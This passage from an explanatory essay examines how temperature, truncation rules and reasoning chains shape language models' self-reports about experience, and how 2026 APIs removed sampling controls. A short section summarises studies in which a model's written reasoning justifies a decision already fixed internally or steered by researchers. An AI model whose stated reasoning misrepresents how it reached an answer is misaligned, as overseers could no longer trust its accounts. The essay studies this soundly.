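The order matters even more when a researcher raises the temperature to find unusual answers. In vLLM's order, a temperature of 1.5 flattens the distribution before the cut, and "do" survives both a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. In llama.cpp's order, the cut comes first, so raising the temperature only redistributes probability among the four remaining tokens, and "do" cannot appear at any temperature.

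Documentation doesn't always make clear whether temperature or truncation is applied first. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, top-p narrows the choice to two tokens and temperature then helps choose between them, which suggests that truncation comes first. The entry on temperature is vaguer and places temperature at the stage when top-p and top-k are applied.

Truncation rules also interact. At the fork, top-k of 3 and top-p of 0.9 each keep three tokens when used alone. But if the software applies top-k first and rescales the probabilities before applying top-p, "don't" and "can't" together reach 90.3%, so top-p keeps only those two and removes "am", which either rule alone would have kept. Nguyen and colleagues mention this kind of double rescaling as a reason to use min-p as the main truncation rule, since developers have tuned the usual settings for each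 rule on its own.

### Rarer or impossible

Low temperature and truncation can both leave a reader with only denials. Drawing more samples could still turn up other replies if a low but nonzero temperature made them rare, but not if truncation removed them.

At T = 0.7 without truncation, "do" has a probability of about 0.6%, so it will probably not appear in ten replies but will probably appear several times in a thousand. If top-p of 0.95 is also on, "do" will never appear at this fork, even in a million replies. In practice, a very low temperature has nearly the same effect, since at T = 0.2 "do" would come up about once in 29 million draws.

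*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's possible replies as a tree, with a branch for each possible token at each step. Truncation removes some branches, and sampling can follow only those that remain. Because extra samples from the truncated tree mostly repeat the same likely branches, Li and colleagues replaced random draws with a method that explores distinct branches one at a time. Even if run to the end, that method would list only the replies that the truncation rule had allowed.

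A reader who knows the temperature can also recover the original probabilities, given enough samples, by raising the observed frequencies to the power T and rescaling them. At T = 0.7, "don't" is almost 16 times as frequent as "am", and 16 to the power 0.7 is about 7, the ratio between the original 62% and 9%. No such calculation works for truncation. Suppose two models differ only in where they put the last 3% of probability at the fork. One puts it all on "do", and the other spreads it over thousands of nonsensical tokens. Under top-p of 0.95, both models produce the same replies in the same proportions. A reader may know that the rule removed at most 5% of the probability, but cannot tell from the replies which tokens it removed.

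By default, vLLM reports token log-probabilities from before the temperature and truncation steps, so a researcher who requests enough of them would see "do" listed at 2% even though the sampler could never choose it.

### Cutting too much

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, asked what truncation is supposed to achieve. Their answer starts from training. A model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and this penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The safest policy is to put a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe a model's distribution as a mixture:

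P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is a number close to 1. Adding Q is a kind of smoothing. Truncation is called "desmoothing" because it is meant to reverse this by keeping the words that have some probability in real text and removing those that have probability only because of Q.

When a model is confident, top-p can remove reasonable words. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 96%. Top-p of 0.95 keeps only that word, so the text can't name any other Donald. After "My name", it kept only "is", although "was" and "'s" are also good English. In general, top-p can remove a word with a probability of almost 1 − p because the probabilities of more likely words already add up to p. Hewitt and colleagues point out that even 1% is a high probability in a vocabulary of 50,000.

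They also tested whether a model could stop repeating itself. They took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times, and let GPT-2 Large continue. With top-p, 47% of the continuations kept repeating, compared with 26% with their own rule, η-sampling. Once a phrase has become the expected continuation, top-p can remove every token that would end the repetition. A chatbot that has already given a stock denial twice in a conversation might keep giving it for the same reason, though the study didn't test that.

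η-sampling removes a word only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold, for example 0.0009, and a threshold that depends on how spread out the distribution is. At the fork, "do" has a probability of 0.02, which is 22 times the fixed threshold, so η-sampling would keep it. A different and quite reasonable idea of what truncation is for would thus leave the experience claim in place.

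Excessive cutting sometimes helps. When the prompt was a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling also let through continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues concede that top-p may be better for answering questions. But people can't check a claim about experience the way they can check the name of a capital.

In their discussion of limitations, they ask "what kinds of sequences are we disallowing?" and judge the question very difficult to answer for any truncation rule, including their own. They add that such rules risk making a model unable to discuss topics and names that are already rare. Their experiments used GPT-2 and English text, but the problem probably persists in newer models. Top-p cuts most heavily when the distribution is confident, and Li and colleagues observe that recent models are so overconfident that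 only a few tokens remain after truncation at each step.

### Is the tail just noise?

The main objection to this concern is that rare replies should be removed. If a model affirms having experiences once in fifty replies, the affirmation could be an accident like the Bolivian Cavalleros, in which case a sampler that removes it gives a more accurate picture of the model.

There is good evidence that the tail contains errors. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on school arithmetic at T = 1, it solved 17.5% of the problems without truncation, 27.7% with top-p and 30.9% with min-p. Li and colleagues cite earlier work linking low-probability tokens to gaps in a model's knowledge. An experience claim could also come from one unlucky draw. If the sampler picks "do", which has a 2% probability, the model has to continue a sentence that begins "As for experience, I do", and it will probably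 continue fluently. A reader then sees a paragraph of apparent testimony that depended on that one token.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that under certain conditions truncation can remove every token that never occurs in real text at that point. Suppose that a model always gives each token at least a fraction f of its true probability. If a bad token has a true probability of zero, the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1, so the model must give those tokens at least f in total. That leaves at most 1 − f for the bad token. A sampler that removes every token with a probability of 1 − f or less therefore removes every bad token.

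The proof supports the objection less than it seems to, because it guarantees only that the surviving tokens are legitimate. The removed tokens may be legitimate too, and Finlayson and colleagues emphasise that a threshold necessarily discards some good ones. The proof also requires a demanding condition. For a threshold of 5%, f has to be 0.95, so the model must never underestimate any token by more than a twentieth of its true probability.

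They also point out that if a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. Such errors arise systematically because a model computes tens of thousands of scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so it cannot represent every possible distribution and gives some tokens the wrong probability. Finlayson and colleagues built an experimental sampler that accounts for this bottleneck. When GPT-2 XL had to continue the word "Taylor", their sampler rejected some implausible tokens to which the model gave high probabilities and accepted plausible ones with lower probabilities.

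Uniform noise is also too small to explain why "Do" has a probability of 2%. Suppose that in Hewitt and colleagues' mixture, as much as a fifth of a model's distribution is uniform noise over 50,000 tokens. Each token then gets 0.0004% from the noise, and "Do" has 5,000 times as much. Smoothing of this kind can explain a stray "Cavalleros", but something in the training data or the prompt must favor a grammatical, relevant word that comes up once in fifty replies. The source could be science fiction about conscious machines, or the way people ordinarily talk about themselves, and the resulting claim may well be false. But the model would still have a real tendency to produce that claim, so its being false would not make it noise.

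It is also unclear what distribution the noise would depart from. Finlayson and colleagues admit that the "true" distribution of language is a fuzzy notion, and they use internet text as a stand-in. That is reasonable for a story or a news report, but there is no such stand-in for a language model's statements about its own experience, because nobody knows the correct answers.

Newer rules are more confident about where the noise starts. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for a "semantic cliff", a sharp drop in the sorted scores that is supposed to separate sensible tokens from the tail. Their rule measures the gap between each score and the next, divides it by the full range of scores and by the token's rank, and cuts at the position where the result is largest:

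wᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / (i × R)

Here z₁ is the highest score, z₂ the next highest, and so on, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Dividing every score by a temperature divides the gaps and the range by that same temperature, so the cut stays in the same place. Ding and colleagues report that this method keeps a model's reasoning usable at a temperature of 10, where top-k, top-p and min-p fail.

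At the fork, min-k would keep only "don't" unless there is an enormous drop after "do". Every self-report that reached the fork would then continue with "don't" at every temperature, although the token's original probability is only 62%. Differences between scores equal differences between the logarithms of the probabilities, so the gap after "don't" is ln(62/22), or 1.04. Division by rank leaves that gap unchanged but reduces the gap after "can't" to 0.45, the one after "am" to 0.27 and the one after "may" to 0.17. (The rule has a fallback that admits more tokens when the scores are nearly flat, but it would not apply here.) The semantic cliff is calculated from the scores alone, so the rule doesn't take into account that "can't" means much the same as "don't" or that "do" means the opposite.

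The objection is therefore right about incoherent text but weak on coherent minority answers. Chatbot developers have good reason to cut the tail, because users want readable replies. But a researcher who wants to know how a model tends to describe itself is better off turning truncation off and discarding the nonsense, which is easy to recognise. If "I do" then appears in 2% of replies, there are still good reasons to doubt it, but the researcher will know that it occurred.

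## What happens to these effects over a whole reply?

A typical reply has dozens or hundreds of steps like the fork after "As for experience, I", and the sampler applies its temperature and truncation rule at each one. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that temperature acts only on the model's next-token probabilities and does not account for how one choice changes the likelihood of later tokens. A setting's effect on the stance of a whole reply therefore depends on how many forks the reply contains and where they occur.

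### How many tokens are forks?

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for forks by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every token of each answer, they swapped in each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times from there, and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question. They counted an abrupt change in the mix of final answers as a fork. The share of questions with at least one fork ranged from 0% for a task about coin flips to 63% for one about joining the last letters of names. Some forks occurred at names or numbers, as one would expect, but others occurred at tokens as trivial as an opening parenthesis.

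Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate, so Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, drew 200 per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the experiment took 1.77 billion tokens. With this many samples, most of the apparent jitter disappeared. The distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then changed sharply at a few forks. Open-ended self-reports may behave differently, because both models are small and the questions had fixed options.

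A cheaper method looks at how evenly the model spreads its probability at each step. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy at each of over a million tokens of reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote about competition mathematics at T = 1. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that if only two tokens share the probability, the more likely one has at least about 99.9%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which corresponds to a 60/40 split between two tokens. Lowering the temperature at these high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it at the other tokens, where it could change little.

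But a high-entropy token isn't always a fork. A model could be evenly split between "don't" and "do not", and the stance would be the same either way. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped plan a solution, and that many of the others only varied the phrasing or the calculation. When Li and colleagues explored alternative branches of a reply, some branches began with a different token but soon produced the same ten tokens as an earlier branch. More than 85% of these would have ended in the same final answer.

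### Why greedy decoding can miss the likeliest reply

Suppose the first word of a reply has a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B. After A, two endings are equally likely. After B, one ending has a 95% chance and the other 5%. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a reply with a probability of 30%, although one of the B replies has a probability of 38%.

A low temperature has an effect in the same direction. The table compares applying a temperature of 0.5 at each token, as samplers do, with applying the same sharpening to the probabilities of whole replies.

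| Reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5 at each token | T = 0.5 on whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 30% | 34.6% | 27.7% |
| A, second ending | 30% | 34.6% | 27.7% |
| B, likely ending | 38% | 30.7% | 44.5% |
| B, unlikely ending | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Sampling token by token at low temperature produces the most likely reply less often than sharpening the distribution over whole replies does. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures differ in general. Low temperature favors tokens that lead to many moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole replies favors tokens that lead to a few very likely ones.

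Whether this changes the stance depends on what the replies mean. If both A replies are denials, greedy decoding at least gives the majority stance. But suppose one A reply is a denial, while the other A reply and the likely B reply leave the question open. Then 68% of replies leave the question open, but greedy decoding still gives a denial every time if the denial is even slightly more likely than the other ending after A.

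Searching for the single most likely reply would not be a good remedy. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes a machine translation experiment where exact search for the most likely output often returned an empty one. One explanation is that even the most likely sequence can have such a low probability that small errors in the model's estimates determine which sequence ranks first. The total probability of each stance is less sensitive to these errors because it sums over many replies.

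### How small changes add up

Small cuts add up over a long reply, just as the unreliable tail does. If a rule cuts 3% of the probability at each of 40 steps, about 70% of untruncated replies (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) will contain at least one token that the rule would have removed.

That figure greatly overstates the effect on stance, since most of the forbidden tokens would have changed only the wording. If the stance can change at only one point in the reply, and the rule removes an experience claim that had a 2% probability there, the distribution of answers shifts by about two percentage points, no matter how many synonyms the rule removes elsewhere.

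The loss can be much larger when a reply has several forks. Suppose a long denial has ten places where the model could add a reservation such as "though I can't be certain", each time with a probability of 4%. At T = 1 without truncation, 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, of replies contain at least one reservation. With a top-p of 0.95, none do, because the alternative at each place has a probability of 96%, which already exceeds the threshold. Top-p cuts at most 5% of the probability at each step, but over the whole reply it eliminates a kind of answer that made up a third of all replies.

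Lowering the temperature can even change which kind of reply is in the majority. Suppose a reply has three places where a reservation could appear, each with a probability of 30%. At T = 1, 66% of replies contain at least one reservation, even though the unreserved wording is more likely at each place, because a flat denial requires the unreserved wording at all three. The share with a reservation falls to 40% at T = 0.5 and to zero with greedy decoding.

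Bigelow and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability that sampling would reach the end of an answer without ever choosing a token that substantially changed the distribution of final answers. It averaged between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task. Noise from using only 30 continuations may account for some of the changes, but the estimate suggests that a reply can easily be one of several that the same model might have given.

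### Why the end of a reply sounds settled

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an early choice can determine the rest of the reply. One question in the 2024 study involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, GPT-3.5's most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At about the 34th token, the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and from then on nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara. The next reasoning step placed Sara in a film she did not appear in. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

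A self-report can develop in the same way. After "No, I don't", the most likely continuation is an explanation of why language models lack experiences. The reader may get three confident paragraphs of explanation whether the "No" had a probability of 55% or 99%.

Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with human speech. Someone who says Billy woke up in a "hole" when they meant "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit the mistake, but a language model might. They suggest a hidden chain of reasoning could make models behave differently.

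### What happens when a model reasons first

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. Suppose that this reasoning ends in denial in 55% of runs and in affirmation in the other 45%, and that the answer follows the reasoning 99% of the time. The probability of a denial is then

0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.549

Each answer looks firm, even to a researcher who checks the probability of the answer token, which will usually be 99% for whichever stance the reasoning reached. That probability measures how reliably the answer follows from one chain of reasoning, so it doesn't show that separate runs split nearly evenly between stances.

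Temperature matters mainly during the reasoning. Lowering it to 0.5 for the answer alone raises the 99% to 99.99% but leaves the overall split at 55/45. If a single token choice in the reasoning produced that split, lowering the temperature to 0.1 for that choice would make it 88/12. Real reasoning involves more such choices, so the result is harder to predict, and the majority answer could even change, as it did with the three reservations. Some providers also offer a reasoning effort setting, which affects how much reasoning the model writes.

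Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, observed both the division between runs and the firm endings. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts the model's decisions were divided, averaging 46.3% "yes". They chose this model because its answers varied, so the figure isn't typical. When the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared, the decision was "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no influence because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. They argue that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to interpret a model, and recommend resampling the text from different points.

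Their work also suggests that a few forks don't always determine the outcome. In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, then moved longer and longer portions of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. A model's reasoning about its own experience could likewise drift towards a stance through many small choices, in which case no single token would be responsible for it.

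The written reasoning may also affect the final answer less than it seems to. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They applied the probes at different stages of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probes were accurate from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose as the reasoning went on.

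Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict whether a model would use an external tool before it had written any reasoning. They also altered the model's internal activity to reverse the decision, which worked in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

If a denial of experience works like a recalled fact, the runs will mostly agree and the temperature of the reasoning will hardly matter. If it works more like an answer to a hard science question, different runs could reason their way to different conclusions, and the sampler would have much more influence. Neither study asked models about themselves, so their results don't show which comparison is better. Rerunning the reasoning many times at T = 1 would at least show how divided the conclusions are. Reading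 the probability of the final token wouldn't show this, although it works well for a one-word answer without reasoning.

### One-word answers and long ones

A forced "Yes" or "No" is chosen in one sampling step, and the temperature formula describes exactly how temperature changes the probabilities at that step. A free reply has more points where the answer can change and more room for reservations, so the same model with the same settings can have a different distribution of answers in each format. A low temperature could then produce a firm "No" in the forced format and an equally firm "I don't know" in a free reply.

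In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found some evidence that the format of an answer affects the moral values a model expresses. They tested five families of models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, a model had to choose one of two actions and write nothing else. In the long format, it had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that best reflected its own preferences. They used the answers in each format to estimate how strongly the model favored each of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy. The estimates from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though training models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the agreement somewhat.

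Part of the disagreement may arise because preferences were inferred differently in the two formats, from choices in the short one and from the order of arguments in the long one. But estimates from 5 arguments also agreed poorly with those from 10 or 20, even though the method was the same. Sampling is another possible cause. Nair and Wang drew ten long answers to the same prompts at T = 0.9 and found that one model, olmo-7b, was particularly inconsistent between draws. They suggest this could explain why its long answers matched its short ones so poorly.

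Although values are not experiences and larger models may be more consistent, one-word results, such as the probabilities of "Yes" that Kaiser and Enderby measured, may not carry over to conversation. A user who asks the same models an open question could get denials much more or much less often.

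## Which sampling settings apply in chat apps and APIs?

People can use commercial models through a chat app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or by writing a program that sends requests to the company's API (application programming interface). The examples so far have assumed that whoever asks the question can choose the temperature and the truncation rule. For years API users mostly could, but in 2026 Anthropic and Google removed that choice from their new models, as OpenAI had already done for most of its reasoning models.

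### Chat apps

A person using a chat app normally doesn't see the temperature setting. The company chooses the sampling settings, the hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning, and it can change any of these without changing the model. Unless the company has published the settings for the app itself, a study of the app should list its temperature as unknown.

A chat app may not use the default temperature in the API documentation, which is often 1, because settings can differ between two routes to the same model. In May 2026, users of AI Studio, Google's website for developers who want to try out Gemini models, noticed that the temperature and top-p controls had disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One user wrote in the forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* that both settings could still be changed through the API. Another reported the same mismatch for Gemini 3.1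 Flash-Lite in *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, and a reply said the lock was intended. A consumer app could differ from both the developer website and the API.

### How the settings disappeared from APIs

Anthropic tightened its rules on sampling settings in steps. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents older Claude models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, advises developers to change either temperature or top-p but never both. Anthropic made this a rule with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and requests that set both began to fail. Claude Opus 4.7 launched on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, by a developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide, reports that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k now returns a 400 error, the web's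 standard code for a request that a server will not process.

Later Claude models kept the restriction with small variations. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, requests to Claude Fable 5, launched in June, must leave top-k unset, set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and set top-p to at least 0.99 but below 1 or leave it unset. LiteLLM, a program that translates requests between providers' formats, documents a 400 error for non-default temperature or top-p on Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, all three settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7. For Fable 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit all three and that some values return an error.

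Google made its change on July 21, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The API ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on these two models, and Google plans to return an error for these settings in future generations. The policy covers all later Gemini models, so it should apply to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13. A custom temperature should therefore not affect Argon's replies, and a researcher can find out with one request whether the model ignores the setting or returns the error.

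OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models accepted only a temperature of 1, with some exceptions that users of OpenAI's developer forum tried to list. A table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2 accepted temperature and top-p when its reasoning was set to "none", its default. According to another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature in requests that didn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 did not, because the default level of reasoning had changed. The exceptions seem to have ended with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as unsupported, and tells developers who used "none" or "minimal" to switch to "low".

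Anthropic and Google have also removed prefilling, which lets a request end with the beginning of the model's own reply. Fork experiments need it to swap in a different token partway through a reply, as Bigelow and colleagues did. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Fable 5.2 both return an error for prefilled requests, so researchers can't start either model's reply with "As for experience, I" and sample what comes next. They can still ask the model to continue a quoted sentence, but that is a different prompt and may have a different answer distribution.

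### Rejected or ignored

When an API rejects a temperature setting with an error, the failure is visible, so nobody can mistake it for data. After Opus 4.7 came out, the code editor Cursor kept sending a temperature with its requests to the model on Bedrock, and the requests failed. A user complained, and the Cursor team confirmed the bug in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

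When an API ignores a setting, the reply looks normal. Suppose a researcher sets the temperature to 0 and asks Gemini 3.6 Flash about its experiences fifty times, but the API ignores the setting. If 90% of the model's replies are denials under the default settings, the researcher will get about 45 denials and five other replies. Readers who believe the temperature was 0 will conclude that the model's answers vary even under greedy decoding, and may attribute this to hardware noise or a near tie between the most likely tokens.

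The mistake can also make evidence look weaker than it is. If all fifty replies are denials and the methods section reports "T = 0", a careful reader will count them as a single answer, even though the sampler could have picked something else each time.

This problem affects comparisons between temperatures most. If a study asks the same questions at "T = 0" and "T = 1" on a model where the temperature setting has no effect, it runs the same experiment twice. Any difference it finds will be due to chance, and the researchers may conclude that temperature doesn't affect self-reports. Some results that seem to hold across temperatures may come from studies like this.

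The lack of an error is poor evidence that a setting worked, even on an API that returns errors for other settings. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k but returns an error for frequency and presence penalties, two settings that discourage repetition. A researcher who has seen a penalty cause an error could reasonably assume that an unsupported temperature setting would cause one too.

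Routing services can also affect which settings apply. OpenRouter, which lets developers reach many companies' models through one API, ignores the temperature in requests to Opus 4.7, although the same value sent directly to Anthropic can cause an error. OpenRouter describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. This is convenient for an app that only needs a reply, but it also means that a research script written for an older Claude model will keep running after someone switches it to one of these models, even though its "temperature = 0" line no longer has any effect. Bifrost, another routing service, silently removes requests for log-probabilities from the calls it passes to Gemini.

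A router can also begin to apply a setting it used to ignore. OpenRouter did this on June 22, 2026 with the reasoning effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. If researchers set the effort and ran the same code before and after that date, the model may have reasoned for different lengths of time in the two periods.

Sometimes a provider changes the model behind an old name. Since October 8, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to the forum users, the older model still responded to a custom temperature through the API in May, but the newer one ignores it. Anyone who reruns a May script that sets T = 0 will now get replies from a different model at a different temperature, without an error message.

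A researcher can catch many of these problems by asking the model for a random number between 1 and 1,000 twenty times without setting a temperature, then twenty times at T = 0. If the numbers vary in the first batch but hardly vary in the second, the setting probably works. If they vary just as much in both, something between the researcher and the sampler has discarded the setting.

### What a fixed setting leaves open

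If a provider accepts only a temperature of 1, outsiders can no longer make a 70/30 split look unanimous by setting the temperature to 0.1. If the provider also doesn't truncate, every reply comes from the reference distribution, which is what a researcher would want. But the provider can still truncate by any amount at a temperature of 1.

Users of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 cannot change its top-p, which the company lists as 0.95. In the earlier example of a long denial with ten possible reservations, 34% of replies would contain a reservation without truncation, and a top-p of 0.95 removed all of these reservations. A top-p of 0.999, which AWS lists as the default for older Claude models, would keep them all. Someone who knows only that the temperature is 1 can't tell whether to expect a reservation in about a third of such replies or in none.

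According to AWS, the lowest top-p a developer can set for Fable 5 is 0.99, which removes at most 1% of the probability at each step. After "As for experience, I", that would still leave "do", with its 2%, among the candidates. But the range limits only what developers may request, and doesn't show what the provider does when they leave the setting out.

Leaving out a setting can also treat models differently. Moonshot AI's default temperature is 0.6 for the Kimi K2 series, 1.0 for the K2 thinking series and 0.0 for the older moonshot-v1 series. Suppose one model from each series has the same 70/30 split between "No" and "Yes" at a single token. At these defaults, the three would answer "No" 80%, 70% and 100% of the time, respectively. A researcher who left the temperature blank to be fair would then report a difference between the models that came entirely from their default temperatures.

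The sampler may do more than apply temperature and truncation. Anthropic watermarks text from some Claude models, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the watermark can be missing if a request changes the sampling settings.

### The same weights under different defaults

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with a sampler of their choice. The developer may recommend settings in a configuration file that comes with the weights, but the serving software or a hosting company can apply others. A request that specifies no settings gets the server's defaults.

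The model-hosting company EmpirioLabs serves Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B with a default temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.95, unless a request overrides them. Someone who runs the same weights at home with llama.cpp's server gets the defaults described earlier, which are a temperature of 0.8 and the same top-p, plus top-k and min-p. The table applies both sets of defaults to the invented probabilities at the fork. The last column uses the defaults for Moonshot AI's K2 series, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 1, and assumes no other truncation.

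| Next token | Reference distribution | EmpirioLabs | llama.cpp server | K2 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 62% | 63.9% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| can't | 22% | 22.7% | 19.6% | 14.4% |
| am | 9% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| may | 4% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| do | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| others | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

Of the three sets of defaults, K2's favor "don't" most heavily, but only they allow "do" to appear. It would appear in about one of every 380 replies that reach the choice between the two words. EmpirioLabs's top-p removes "do" completely, although its temperature alone would reproduce the reference distribution.

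The differences are larger in the long denial with ten possible reservations. No reply contains a reservation under the EmpirioLabs or llama.cpp defaults, because both include a top-p of 0.95. About 5% of replies contain one under the K2 defaults, compared with 34% in the reference distribution. Two people who ask the same model the same question under different defaults could therefore disagree about whether it ever qualifies its denials.

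Researchers who control the server can avoid this by setting the temperature to 1 and turning off top-k, top-p and min-p. Leaving those settings out of the request isn't enough, since llama.cpp turns on all three by default.

### Why providers removed the settings

Google's guidance for Gemini 3 models recommends the default temperature of 1 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex reasoning. This fits what Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, whose text became repetitive at low temperatures. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has many more chances to start looping. The entries in OpenAI's and Anthropic's migration guides tell developers to leave the settings out but don't give a reason.

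Many developers used a low temperature to get consistent output. Google instead suggests a system instruction (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) with explicit rules for the task. Google Cloud also recommends adjusting the thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons, and supplying a schema, a template that the reply must fit. These suggestions are sensible for tasks such as extracting dates from invoices.

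For self-reports, system instructions and output schemas are poor substitutes for temperature settings. Temperature changes how the sampler uses the network's probabilities, while a system instruction changes the probabilities themselves. A rule such as "always describe yourself in the same way" would probably make the answers more uniform, but they would be answers to a different prompt. Kaiser and Enderby's instruction to answer "Yes" to everything was an extreme case. A schema that permits only "yes" or "no" can hide a model's uncertainty, just as truncation can.

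The thinking level could also affect self-reports, because a model might reach a different conclusion with more or less reasoning. Anthropic's default effort is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, and neither model lets users turn reasoning off. A researcher who compares the two models' self-reports under default settings is therefore also comparing two levels of effort.

### Questioning the product or the model

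One could argue that researchers should simply question AI products at their default settings. People form their views of AI from the systems they use, with the settings companies chose, and few will ever talk to a model at T = 1 with all truncation off. Also, if Google is right about looping, a Gemini 3 model may not be working properly when it replies at a low temperature, which is a practical reason to keep the defaults.

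The argument also has a more philosophical version. A network can't produce a reply without some sampler, so why should the company's sampler count as a distortion and the researcher's as neutral?

The reference distribution (T = 1 without truncation) is neutral only in the sense that, over many draws, each reply appears about as often as the network's probabilities imply. Other settings generally make some replies more frequent than that and others less frequent.

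A researcher who wants to know what users of a chat app read about machine experience should test the app with its own settings, because replies from a carefully configured laboratory copy could be misleading. But a change in the app's replies doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed. Suppose a company adds a top-p of 0.95 to its app, and the app's long denials of experience no longer include reservations. A study could correctly report that the app now sounds more certain, but a news story saying that the model itself had become more certain would be wrong, because the network and its probabilities haven't changed.

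The settings and hidden instructions for Opus 4.7 may differ between Anthropic's API, OpenRouter and an app, and they can change from one month to the next. Researchers reporting a finding about a deployed system therefore need to state how and when they accessed it, as well as the model's name.

Outside researchers can't change the sampler in GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 to see how much it adds to the firmness of a denial, so they have to attribute the denial to the whole system. They can measure the sampler's effect in an open-weight model by asking the same questions with a product's settings and again at T = 1 without truncation.

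## Are repeated answers to the same question independent?

A researcher who asks a model the same question fifty times and gets 35 denials will usually report that it denies 70% of the time, give or take about 13 percentage points. Both numbers assume that the replies are independent draws from the answer distribution, meaning that someone who already knew the probabilities couldn't predict some replies any better by seeing the others. If something links the replies, the margin of error is too small, and fifty matching answers may provide little more evidence than one. This can happen even at a temperature of 1 with truncation off.

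### Seeds, stored replies and long chats

A computer generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose a model's first token has a 70% chance of being "No" and a 30% chance of being "Yes". A researcher who sends the same seed with all fifty requests will get the same answer fifty times, apart from hardware effects. That answer would be "No" for about 70% of seeds and "Yes" for the rest. Giving each request its own seed, numbered from 1 to 50, avoids this and still lets another laboratory repeat the experiment.

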